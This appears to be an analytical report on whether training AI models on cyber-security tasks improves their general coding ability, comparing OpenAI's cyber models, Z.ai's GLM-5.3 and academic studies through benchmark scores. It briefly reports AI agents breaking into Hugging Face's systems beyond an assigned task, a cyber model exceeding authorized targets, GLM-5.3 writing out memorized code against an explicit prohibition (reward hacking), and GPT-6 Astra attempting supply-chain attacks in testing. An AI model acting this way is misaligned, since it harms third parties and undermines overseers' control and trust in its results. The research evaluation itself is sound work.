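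Judging by the 2026 *CyberGym-E2E* results, newer agents are much better at producing patches but still have trouble finding and confirming flaws. The results don't measure how much models have improved, because *CyberGym-E2E* and the earlier benchmark use different programs, tools and checks. The *P2Patch* attacks on accepted patches also showed that repair is not a solved problem. In both the old and new results, finding the flaw is harder than fixing it. Ordinary debugging also depends on finding the flaw, and a programmer may spend hours looking for a mistake that takes a minute to correct. If cyber training improves that search, there is good reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

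### Compared with ordinary coding

Even if cyber training teaches models to understand code, ordinary programming tasks might do so just as well. They also involve tracing data and testing guesses, and they are closer to what most users want. Cyber training may still have an advantage, because a model can complete ordinary tasks with code that works on expected inputs, while finding a vulnerability requires considering inputs the programmer never thought of. Testing this would require comparing cyber training with ordinary coding training on the same budget, which none of these studies did.

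The closest evidence is about the reverse question, whether general training improves security skills. Nie and colleagues added reasoning examples from mathematics, coding and science to their training data, and separately tried adding only the coding examples. Neither improved vulnerability detection. Nie and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen plenty of similar code. If that is right, security data might help more than additional coding examples would, but so might data from any other unfamiliar task.

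In a further experiment, however, Rahman and colleagues replaced the seven security concepts with labels for ordinary parts of a program, such as loops, arithmetic and constant assignments. Detection still improved, by roughly three quarters as much as with the security concepts. Much of the apparent learning about vulnerabilities may therefore have been learning about the structure of code, which a developer could teach without any security content.

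These studies give reasonable evidence that security work shares skills with other programming. They suggest that training strengthens those skills only under some conditions. Models that learned from explanations carried more over to unfamiliar code than models that learned from verdicts alone, though neither kind was reliable. The studies provide no real evidence that security tasks strengthen these skills more than ordinary coding does.

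Training by large developers could produce better or worse results than these studies found. The models in the studies were small, and most of them judged one function at a time. Tasks like those in CyberGym require a working proof of concept, so a model would earn no reward for just noticing that code looks suspicious, the shortcut that produced so many false alarms on patched functions.

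## How developers include cyber data in training

Large developers could answer this question better than academic groups because they train on many more tasks and test each model on a wide range of abilities. But most of what they publish about cyber data is a sentence or two in a product announcement. These announcements describe two practices. One is to include cyber tasks in the training of a general model, along with coding, mathematics and office work. The other is to train a copy of a finished general model further for security customers. The horizontal claim is about general models, so a separate cyber model, however good at security, is only indirect evidence.

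### OpenAI's general models

In the post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI says it is "investing in strengthening our models for defensive cybersecurity tasks". The same sentence mentions auditing code and patching vulnerabilities as work that OpenAI's tools will make easier for defenders. OpenAI doesn't say in the post which security tasks, if any, it trains its models on.

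OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) is much clearer, describing the model as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". GPT-5.3-Codex is a general coding model that OpenAI also promotes for making slides and analysing spreadsheets. It is therefore an example of including cyber data in a general model's training mixture, which is the case the horizontal claim is about.

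The announcement omits nearly all the other details needed to test the claim, including whether the vulnerability tasks came in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, how many there were, and what share of the training budget they took. "Identify" could mean describing a flaw in words or confirming it with an input that triggers it. OpenAI also gives no specific reason for this training. The surrounding passage is about helping defenders find and fix flaws faster while slowing misuse, and it doesn't suggest that the training would make the model a better programmer.

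If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model trained to identify vulnerabilities, earlier models became good at security without that training. In the December post, OpenAI reports that scores on capture-the-flag contests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That fits the reverse of the horizontal claim, that general training improves cyber ability. But OpenAI could have trained the earlier models on such contests or other security tasks without contradicting its statement about GPT-5.3-Codex.

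The scores published with GPT-5.3-Codex show that a simple before-and-after comparison can establish little about the effect of vulnerability training. The model gained 10.2 points over GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag contests and 13.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only 0.4 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Its largest gain, 26.5 points, was on OSWorld-Verified, which requires a model to see and operate a visual desktop. Vulnerability training seems an unlikely cause of that gain, so OpenAI must have made many other changes between the two models. Any of those changes could also account for the Terminal-Bench result.

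Some cyber data is instead meant to teach a model when to refuse. OpenAI began this kind of safety training with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A developer could therefore truthfully report using a large amount of cyber data even if the model had never practised finding a flaw.

Models also see security material during pretraining, even when developers don't add it deliberately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data. The public internet contains many vulnerability reports, security textbooks and repaired programs. A general model with no cyber tasks in its post-training has therefore probably been trained on a lot of security material already, so an experiment that adds such tasks measures the effect of practice more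 than that of first exposure to the subject.

### Separate cyber models

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI released four models specifically for security work, each made by further training a general model. One of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, came out in two versions. The table lists these models with GPT-5.3-Codex for comparison.

| Model (2026) | Kind of model | Aim of the cyber training | Reason given |
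|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | General coding model | Identifying vulnerabilities | None specific to the training |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | Version of GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals; analysing compiled programs without their source code | Supporting defensive work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview (May) | Version of GPT-5.5 | Mainly fewer refusals | Supporting authorized work that GPT-5.5 refuses |
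| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full (June) | Version of GPT-5.5 | Finding and helping to patch flaws; fewer refusals | Helping defenders get from findings to fixes |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August) | Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding unknown flaws; developing exploits; fewer refusals | Supporting authorized research and testing |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Version of GPT-6 Astra | Finding and validating exploitable flaws; staying within authorized targets | Supporting authorized vulnerability research |

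The announcements for GPT-5.3-Codex through GPT-5.6-Cyber don't give the number of cyber tasks used in training or their share of the training budget. They also don't say whether the general models behind the cyber versions had vulnerability training. The word "first" in the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement suggests that later models would have it too. If they did, comparing a cyber model with its general counterpart shows the effect of adding security training to a model that already had some.

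Much of the extra training changes which requests the models refuse. OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The company intended it for people who had kept running into refusals, such as penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems.

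Cyber models can be much more willing than general models to carry out advanced security requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of such requests and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Removing OpenAI's external request filters raised that only to 2.0%, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training.

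Refusals make scores on security benchmarks harder to interpret, because a model that declines a task fails it even if it could have done it. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Some of that improvement may have come from fewer refusals. On CyberGym, where the tasks are less sensitive, the gain was smaller, from 81.8% to 85.6%.

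Even within security, the specialized training didn't help on every test. According to the August announcement, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on another internal test, which requires finding flaws and writing a good report on them. OpenAI thinks this is because the model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when both models had 600.

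OpenAI says the model improved on some of the specialized tasks "that we directly trained for". This counts slightly against the horizontal claim. If training on some security tasks doesn't reliably improve performance on others, it seems unlikely to improve performance on office work. But Sol was already very good at security before this extra training and may have had little left to learn from it. A model that had never practised cyber tasks could benefit more from them.

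Comparing the general abilities of a cyber model and its general counterpart would be more relevant, and OpenAI is well placed to do it. The two models share all their training until the cyber model's extra training begins, so a difference in their coding scores would be much easier to explain than the difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. In the June announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber improved at security while "retaining GPT‑5.5's general-purpose intelligence", but it gives only security scores. The August announcement also has no general scores. OpenAI doesn't claim that general ability improved, though it would have had some reason to mention it if it had seen the cyber model become better at ordinary programming. This is only weak evidence that there was no such improvement, since the announcements are addressed to people who buy security tools.

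Even with published coding scores, a matched-budget comparison would need another copy of the general model, trained further on ordinary coding. Both copies would also need the same training to refuse less, or none, because that training might affect how they behave on other tasks.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI therefore also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorized (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). In a test designed to measure this, the model went beyond the authorized targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Keeping to the limits of an assignment is useful for agents in almost any job, so this part of the training could conceivably carry over more widely than the security skills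 do.

### Why the cyber models are separate products

Someone could argue that these separate models are evidence against the horizontal claim, because if security training improved a model's abilities generally, OpenAI would put all of it into the general model instead of making a special version.

The access rules suggest a simpler explanation for the separate models. OpenAI can't offer everyone a model that accepts 95% of advanced attack requests, so it has to keep the permissive version apart from the public one. Customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber must verify their identity, agree to monitoring and accept legal restrictions on its use. For GPT-6 Cyber, according to Riley, requests through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved networks by default. A developer would need such an arrangement even if it gave the public model the same training in finding flaws.

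OpenAI's advice to customers also fits this explanation. In May it recommended GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters for most security work, including code review and checking patches, and said more specialized access was relevant only when the model still refused authorized work. In August it gave similar advice about GPT-5.6 Sol. The general models were evidently good enough at security for most professionals. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-6 Cyber and found it broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, but stronger on long tasks with many steps.

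In the April post, OpenAI predicted that future models would "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today". If that is right, the specialized training gives a model only a short-lived advantage. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether this would be because general training teaches security skills very effectively or because it adds more security tasks to each new general model.

Other developers also restrict access to strong security abilities. Riley reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, in September 2026, and that Anthropic reorganized its programme for verified security users into three tiers a week later. These restrictions don't show how much cyber data a model was trained on, because a developer might also impose them on a model that became dangerous without any security training.

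### Anthropic, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be a model of that kind, since it is very strong at security and reportedly had no security-specific training. Z.ai added vulnerability-discovery tasks to the post-training of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is a general model, so it is relevant to the horizontal claim in the same way as GPT-5.3-Codex.

The case of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, is unclear. It trained its Kimi K3 model partly through separate experts, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the company's technical report. Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine experts, each for a particular combination of subject area and level of effort. Finally, it merged them through distillation, in which one model learns from others. In this version, the final model attempts tasks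 itself, and the experts act as its teachers.

The notes don't name the subject areas, so security may or may not be one of them. There may also be fewer areas than experts, perhaps only three if each area has three levels of effort. Diogenes / Oratis mention an evaluation of K3's cyber capability, but developers test for dangerous abilities whether or not they trained the model in them, so the evaluation doesn't show that security is one of the areas.

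If one of the experts did specialize in security, Moonshot would have most of what it needs to test whether security training improves other abilities. Before the merger, it could give that expert a coding test and compare the result with the score of the model all the experts started from. An expert trained on another subject with the same budget would provide a second comparison. After the merger, the effect of security training would be much harder to isolate, because the final model would also have learned programming from a coding expert.

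The line between coding data and cyber data is also unclear. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Developers usually make such tasks from past changes to real projects, and some of those changes fix vulnerabilities. A collection this large probably includes some security patches, even if nobody labelled them as such.

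Two developers with identical data could therefore report different cyber shares, depending on how they counted. A published share would be most useful with a description of the tasks, including whether the model had to find, confirm, exploit or repair the flaw.

### The market for training environments

Developers buy some of their training environments from other companies. Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 sellers by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some sell imitation websites on which models practise clicking and typing. These often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Demand is highest for coding environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to turn their private code into more coding environments.

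They describe different buying habits at the large American developers. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new company's first customer. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and it is building its own team to produce data. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying and are particularly interested in coding and computer use. Most suppliers keep their environments secret and sell them under exclusive contracts, which is one reason outsiders know so little about which tasks any model has been trained on.

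A purchase can also affect more than one model, because developers reuse the imitation websites for later models and save the records of earlier attempts as training data, according to Kourabi and Patel. Some of these records go into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. They write that OpenAI combines data from its various programmes in this way and that performance improves across the board.

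If developers handle security environments similarly, successful attempts by a separate cyber model could end up in the training data of the next general model. No public evidence shows that OpenAI does this with cyber data, but it would be an easy way to add security training to a general model without announcing it. It would also blur the distinction between the two practices.

Bugcrowd, where Brumley works, sells environments specifically for security. *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*, an undated Bugcrowd sales page, advertises more than 100,000 environments, all built from real vulnerabilities in open-source software. The page refers to five kinds of task but describes only four: exploiting a known vulnerability, detecting an unknown one, patching, and auditing, in which the model must find every vulnerability in a program and rank its findings by confidence.

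These are a seller's claims, and the page offers little support for them. It names no customers, and its one testimonial comes from an unnamed head of machine-learning infrastructure at an unnamed "Frontier AI Research Lab", who says that building even a few hundred environments in-house would have taken the whole team years. The seller also advertises the environments as resistant to reward hacking, with automatic checks that give the model "Just ground truth".

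That last claim is hard to believe without qualification. The *P2Patch* attacks on accepted patches showed that an automatic check can easily approve a patch that fails under attack. Audit tasks must be even harder to grade, because no list of known flaws can contain every vulnerability in a large program. Bugcrowd may have good solutions to these problems, but the page doesn't describe them.

Bugcrowd's page lists no prices, but at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard about for training environments in general, its 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million. Computing would add about $240 million, based on the estimate they cite of about $2,400 per task. A bulk buyer would presumably pay less per task, and few developers would want the entire catalogue. Even at a tenth of this total, a developer would want to know whether spending the money on ordinary coding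 tasks would improve the model's general abilities more.

American suppliers may be selling to Chinese developers too. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest data companies, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they name no source. In August 2026 the newsletter article *GLM-5.3* reported, partly from rumour, that American data companies were driving the growth of China's market. It suggested that Chinese developers might be buying many of the same environments as American developers and releasing the resulting models sooner, but warned of "large error bars" on the scale of the trade.

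Neither account shows that Z.ai or Moonshot bought security environments. If developers in both countries do use the same environments, similar patterns in their models' scores would be less informative. For example, if two general models both improved at security and coding after training on the same supplier's tasks, they might not be independent evidence for the horizontal claim, because both results could depend on some peculiarity of that supplier's product.

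According to the same article, many companies buy data for the benchmarks where they are behind. A developer with a poor CyberGym score might therefore order thousands of vulnerability tasks to raise that score, without expecting the model's other abilities to improve.

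## GLM-5.3 and other released models as evidence

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is unusually good evidence of what happens when a developer adds vulnerability tasks to the training of a general model. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and published both models' scores on many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security. The two models share a base model, so better pretraining can't explain the difference in their scores.

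### Whether Z.ai trained it on security tasks

Z.ai wrote in its launch post, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The newsletter article *GLM-5.3* quotes the post as mentioning "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". News reports disagreed over whether the extra tasks included security.

The technology news outlet KrASIA reported that Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that its cyber ability appeared as the company used longer and more varied software development environments. But Axios (2026), in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as...*, reported that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws.

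Z.ai's wording encouraged the view that the model's cyber capability was a by-product. The title of its launch post refers to "Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and AI researchers usually call an ability emergent when nobody aimed for it. The model page *GLM-5.3* is worded more carefully, stating that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. That could be true even if Z.ai was deliberately training the capability. The more specific accounts are therefore probably right that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, and the surprise was how fast the ability grew and how far it extended into exploitation. KrASIA's sentence can also be true as written, since a general model with some security tasks in its training is not a dedicated cybersecurity model.

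Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so the share of security tasks is unknown. It has disclosed more about the coding tasks, which it designed to resemble long engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find why a machine-learning training system was slow, speed it up, and prove that the output hadn't got worse. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. It accepted an automatic grader only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed both an untouched task and an unfinished one.

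The training method also changed. Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, describes a new distillation system in its article *GLM-5.3*. As in Moonshot's training of Kimi K3, the model writes its own answers and learns from several teacher models, each in the subject where that teacher is strongest.

### How much the scores rose

A gain of seven or eight points can mean quite different things at different levels. Going from 3% to 11% nearly quadruples the number of tasks solved, while going from 77% to 84% adds less than a tenth. Comparing odds, meaning successes per failure, makes such gains easier to compare. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of tasks that the old and new models solve, the change in odds is:

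*change in odds = [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)]*

On ExploitGym with a two-hour limit, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 tasks and failed 840, so its odds of solving a task were 29 ÷ 840, or 0.035. GLM-5.3 solved 105 and failed 764, so its odds were 0.137, which is 4.0 times as high. On CyberGym, the odds were 3.39 for GLM-5.2 and 5.45 for GLM-5.3, which is 1.6 times as high.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
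|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 77.2 | 84.5 | 1.6 |
| ExploitGym (two hours) | Turning a flaw into a working exploit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 4.0 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a complete exploit | 24.4 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSWE | Long software engineering tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working through a terminal | 81.0 | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Working through a terminal, harder tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
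| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | 23.8 | 28.5 | 1.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 54.7 | 62.5 | 1.4 |

The calculation treats each score as the share of tasks passed. The last column has no entry for ExploitBench because a model can raise its score on that benchmark without completing any more exploits.

Some of these multiples are quite uncertain. Treating the ExploitGym tasks as independent trials gives that benchmark's multiple a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.1. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so with one attempt at each, its interval would be about 1.4 to 4.0. The scores therefore can't establish that exploitation improved more than ordinary software engineering did. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 multiple depends heavily on GLM-5.2's very low score of 4.6%. If that model's true success rate were 6%, the multiple would fall from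 8.2 to 6.2.

The CyberGym multiple may be too low, because Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks. If a tenth of all the tasks were impossible to pass, GLM-5.2 would have solved 85.8% of the rest and GLM-5.3 93.9%, and the odds of solving a task would have risen by a factor of about 2.5.

GLM-5.3 improved at more than security in outside tests. KrASIA reports that it ranked second on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 on its index of nine kinds of economically useful task, seven points above the model's predecessor.

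Real discoveries would be better evidence of skill at finding flaws than CyberGym is, but the published count doesn't isolate what GLM-5.3 contributed. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws. For its article *GLM-5.3*, the technology company Noze examined Z.ai's public register and found that several organisations had submitted the entries. The security company Clouditera submitted 56% of them, and two university laboratories submitted another 22%. Only 53 of the 2,436 findings were public at the time.

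### From finding flaws to exploiting them

If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 mainly for discovery, the ExploitGym result looks like transfer from one cyber task to another. That is plausible because someone who has traced how a typed number reaches the wrong part of memory already knows much of what an exploit needs, such as which input controls the read and what lies nearby. According to KrASIA, Z.ai also acknowledged that the model was better at code review, discovery and verification than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, as one would expect if its training had mostly covered the early stages.

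Differences in testing probably don't explain the improvement. Z.ai converts each model's output into time using a standard speed for that model, so a faster model can write more before the time limit. At the 115 tokens per second that Z.ai assumes for GLM-5.3, two hours of uninterrupted writing would produce 828,000 tokens. The model page gives no speed for GLM-5.2, which might have been limited to fewer tokens. But GLM-5.2 solved only 39 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two, so speed could account for the gap only if GLM-5.2 were extremely slow.

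There are at least two other explanations for the improvement. GLM-5.3 may also have practised exploitation, or it may have become better at long tasks in general. Building an exploit takes many dependent steps, and so do the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks, where the odds rose even more. The multiples in the table track the length of the work about as well as they track its connection with security. Agents' Last Exam doesn't fit this pattern, because its tasks have a default limit of four hours but the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3. Long practice on engineering jobs evidently didn't help equally with all long jobs.

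It is also unclear how much of an exploitation score comes from exploiting the intended flaw. In ExploitBench, a model sometimes reaches a step by using a different bug in the same program. Noze, citing the benchmark's paper, reports that the share of steps reached through the intended bug ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% across models. Using a different bug is a real attacking skill, but it weakens the simple explanation that a model learns to understand a flaw and then exploits it.

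Tests by Irregular also raise doubts about the model's skill at finding flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. This memory sometimes gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but at other times it only supported a finding the model had already made.

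Using memory broke no rules in that test. In separate tests, Irregular prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so on the way to correct answers. The researchers regard this as a form of reward hacking and warn that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the habit.

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same pretraining, so memorized code is unlikely to account for all of GLM-5.3's improvement. Post-training may still have made GLM-5.3 better at using what it memorized, or included more open-source code. Memorization would be a poor basis for a horizontal skill, because remembering popular projects helps with benchmarks built from them but can't help much with debugging a company's private code, which was not in the training data.

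GLM-5.3 can nonetheless carry out attacks that need more than a good memory. Irregular also gave it 13 scenarios that required it to plan and complete multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In those three, it moved between machines, found alternative routes when one failed, and wrote and repaired its own tools. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), also reports that the model could build complete exploits on its own.

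### Whether the security tasks improved its coding

GLM-5.3 became much better at coding after training that included vulnerability tasks. But the training also added many more coding tasks, more computing power and a new way of learning from teacher models, which weakens the result as evidence for the horizontal claim. Any of these changes could have raised the DeepSWE score without the security tasks, and the extra coding practice seems the most obvious cause.

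The published scores don't show whether the DeepSWE result would have been higher or lower than 66.9 if the security share of the training budget had gone to more coding. Only a matched-budget comparison could show that.

GLM-5.3's results count against the idea that vulnerability tasks seriously damage other abilities. It beat GLM-5.2 on every benchmark in the table, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has little to do with software. Its rating on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work run by Artificial Analysis, rose from 1508 to 1769. Any harm from the security tasks was small enough for the rest of the training to outweigh it. This is useful to a developer that wants a model to be good at security anyway, even if security training doesn't improve the model's other abilities.

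It is also difficult to say how much the added tasks did for security, because earlier GLM models had been improving rapidly too. Noze lists scores of 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1 on the public CyberGym leaderboard. Adding Z.ai's own figures for the next two models gives this sequence:

| Step | CyberGym score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 23.5 to 43.2 | 2.5 |
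| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | 43.2 to 68.7 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | 68.7 to 77.2 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 77.2 to 84.5 | 1.6 |

The step with reported deliberate vulnerability training was smaller than either of the first two. Faulty tasks may have limited the later scores, and Z.ai may have used security tasks for the earlier models too. But no step in the sequence looks like a sudden jump caused by a new kind of data.

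GLM-5.2 was already strong at security when the extra training began. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. If anything, then, GLM-5.2 was slightly more advanced in security than in its overall abilities.

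### General models that became good at security

Several leading models offer evidence of the reverse effect, in which general training improves cyber ability. The most prominent is Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues call the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic reportedly did not train it on security tasks. Fasano and colleagues add that Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability because AI was improving so quickly.

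That report most naturally means that Anthropic built no training environments for teaching hacking. The model's pretraining data must still have included security material, and its ordinary coding tasks probably did too. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that a model can become excellent at security without a dedicated training programme, but much weaker evidence that a model could do so without any security material.

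OpenAI's models provide a second example, although the evidence is less direct. In a report covered by Pogorelec, Irregular said that the progress it saw in GLM-5.3 on multistage attacks had appeared earlier in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5.2 came two months before GPT-5.3-Codex, so the ability to carry out multistage attacks, like skill at capture-the-flag contests, began to appear before OpenAI's first announced vulnerability training.

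Coding ability doesn't guarantee exploitation skill, however. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE but solved only 36 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, about a third as many. General training can apparently produce models that program equally well but differ widely in exploitation skill, and differences in security training may be part of the reason.

By late 2026, the strongest general models were well ahead of any of these. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's multistage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. In a separate test on real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are presumably rough. Neither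 model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

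In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which describes tests of the two models on a simulated company network. Both took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

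The conditions favoured the attackers because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the difference from Sol is striking.

OpenAI may well have trained the Astra models on vulnerabilities, as it did GPT-5.3-Codex, so the Astra models can't be added to Mythos Preview as proof that general training is enough. If they did get that training, their skill could come from it, from general improvements or from both. "General-purpose" describes what customers can use a model for, and a large part of such a model's training may still have been on security.

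### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training GPT-6 Astra further on security work, so it gives a narrower comparison. Irregular found that GPT-6 Cyber led mainly on long tasks, and its lead is fairly modest for a model with that extra training.

One reason may be that the general model had little left to gain on some tests. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a specialised version couldn't score higher, however much it learned. The benchmark still separated the leading models a few months earlier, when GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 in Z.ai's comparison.

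Another reason may be that part of the extra training taught GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorised targets. That wouldn't necessarily help it find more flaws, and in some tests it might even make the model fail where a less careful one would succeed by going outside the assignment.

GPT-6 Cyber's advantage on long tasks is the most interesting result for the horizontal claim. If security practice taught the model to keep track of a complicated job, that skill should also help with long programming jobs. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 3.0 would be suitable tests, since they contain such jobs and the models of August 2026 still had room to improve on them. Irregular's comparison can't show whether the skill carries over, because its tasks are all about security and GPT-6 Cyber may only have learned more about how long attacks unfold.

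## What training studies show about other abilities

GLM-5.3 changed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of its security tasks. Research groups can run cleaner tests by training an open model mainly on security data and comparing it with the original. Such studies usually find large gains in security. Far fewer also measure coding or reasoning after training, and those that do often include so much other training data that it is hard to attribute any wider gain to the security data.

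### OpenAegis

The largest model in these studies is OpenAegis. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made it by fine-tuning Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, to produce proofs of concept, patch vulnerabilities and answer security questions. With an hour for each CyberGym task, Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6% and OpenAegis solved 58.1%. OpenAegis also beat its teacher model, GLM-5.2, which scored 43.3% under the same conditions. Z.ai reports 77.2% for GLM-5.2 in its own tests, so scores depend heavily on the tools and time allowed, and only those from the same set-up are comparable.

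Yang and colleagues ran only one benchmark, CyberGym. They give no scores for coding, mathematics or general knowledge, so the 28.5-point gain is evidence about cyber capability alone. They also trained on all three kinds of task together and did not try leaving one out, so their results don't show whether the patching examples helped the model produce proofs of concept. They leave proper tests of patching and question answering to future work.

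The model's behaviour did change in ways that might be useful elsewhere. Across all attempts, OpenAegis built programs with a sanitizer 1,795 times, compared with 155 for Qwen 3.5. The share of attempts in which it submitted five or more answers fell from 10.4% to 2.0%. Checking a fix before submitting it helps with any kind of programming, and Ritchie and colleagues saw a similar change after training on office work. But a sanitizer is a specialist tool, and OpenAegis may only check its work this much when it recognises a security task. Running both models on an ordinary coding benchmark would be a simple way to find out. The paper announces the release of OpenAegis, so outsiders could do this.

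### Security patches compared with terminal tasks

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to a matched-budget comparison in *CVE-Factory*. They turned more than 1,000 entries from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities into patching tasks and recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of these recordings, and fine-tuned another copy on 4,000 recordings of general terminal work, with the same number of passes through the data. They tested on LiveCVEBench and PatchEval, which measure patching, and on an 80-task version of Terminal-Bench.

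| Further training of Qwen3-32B | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
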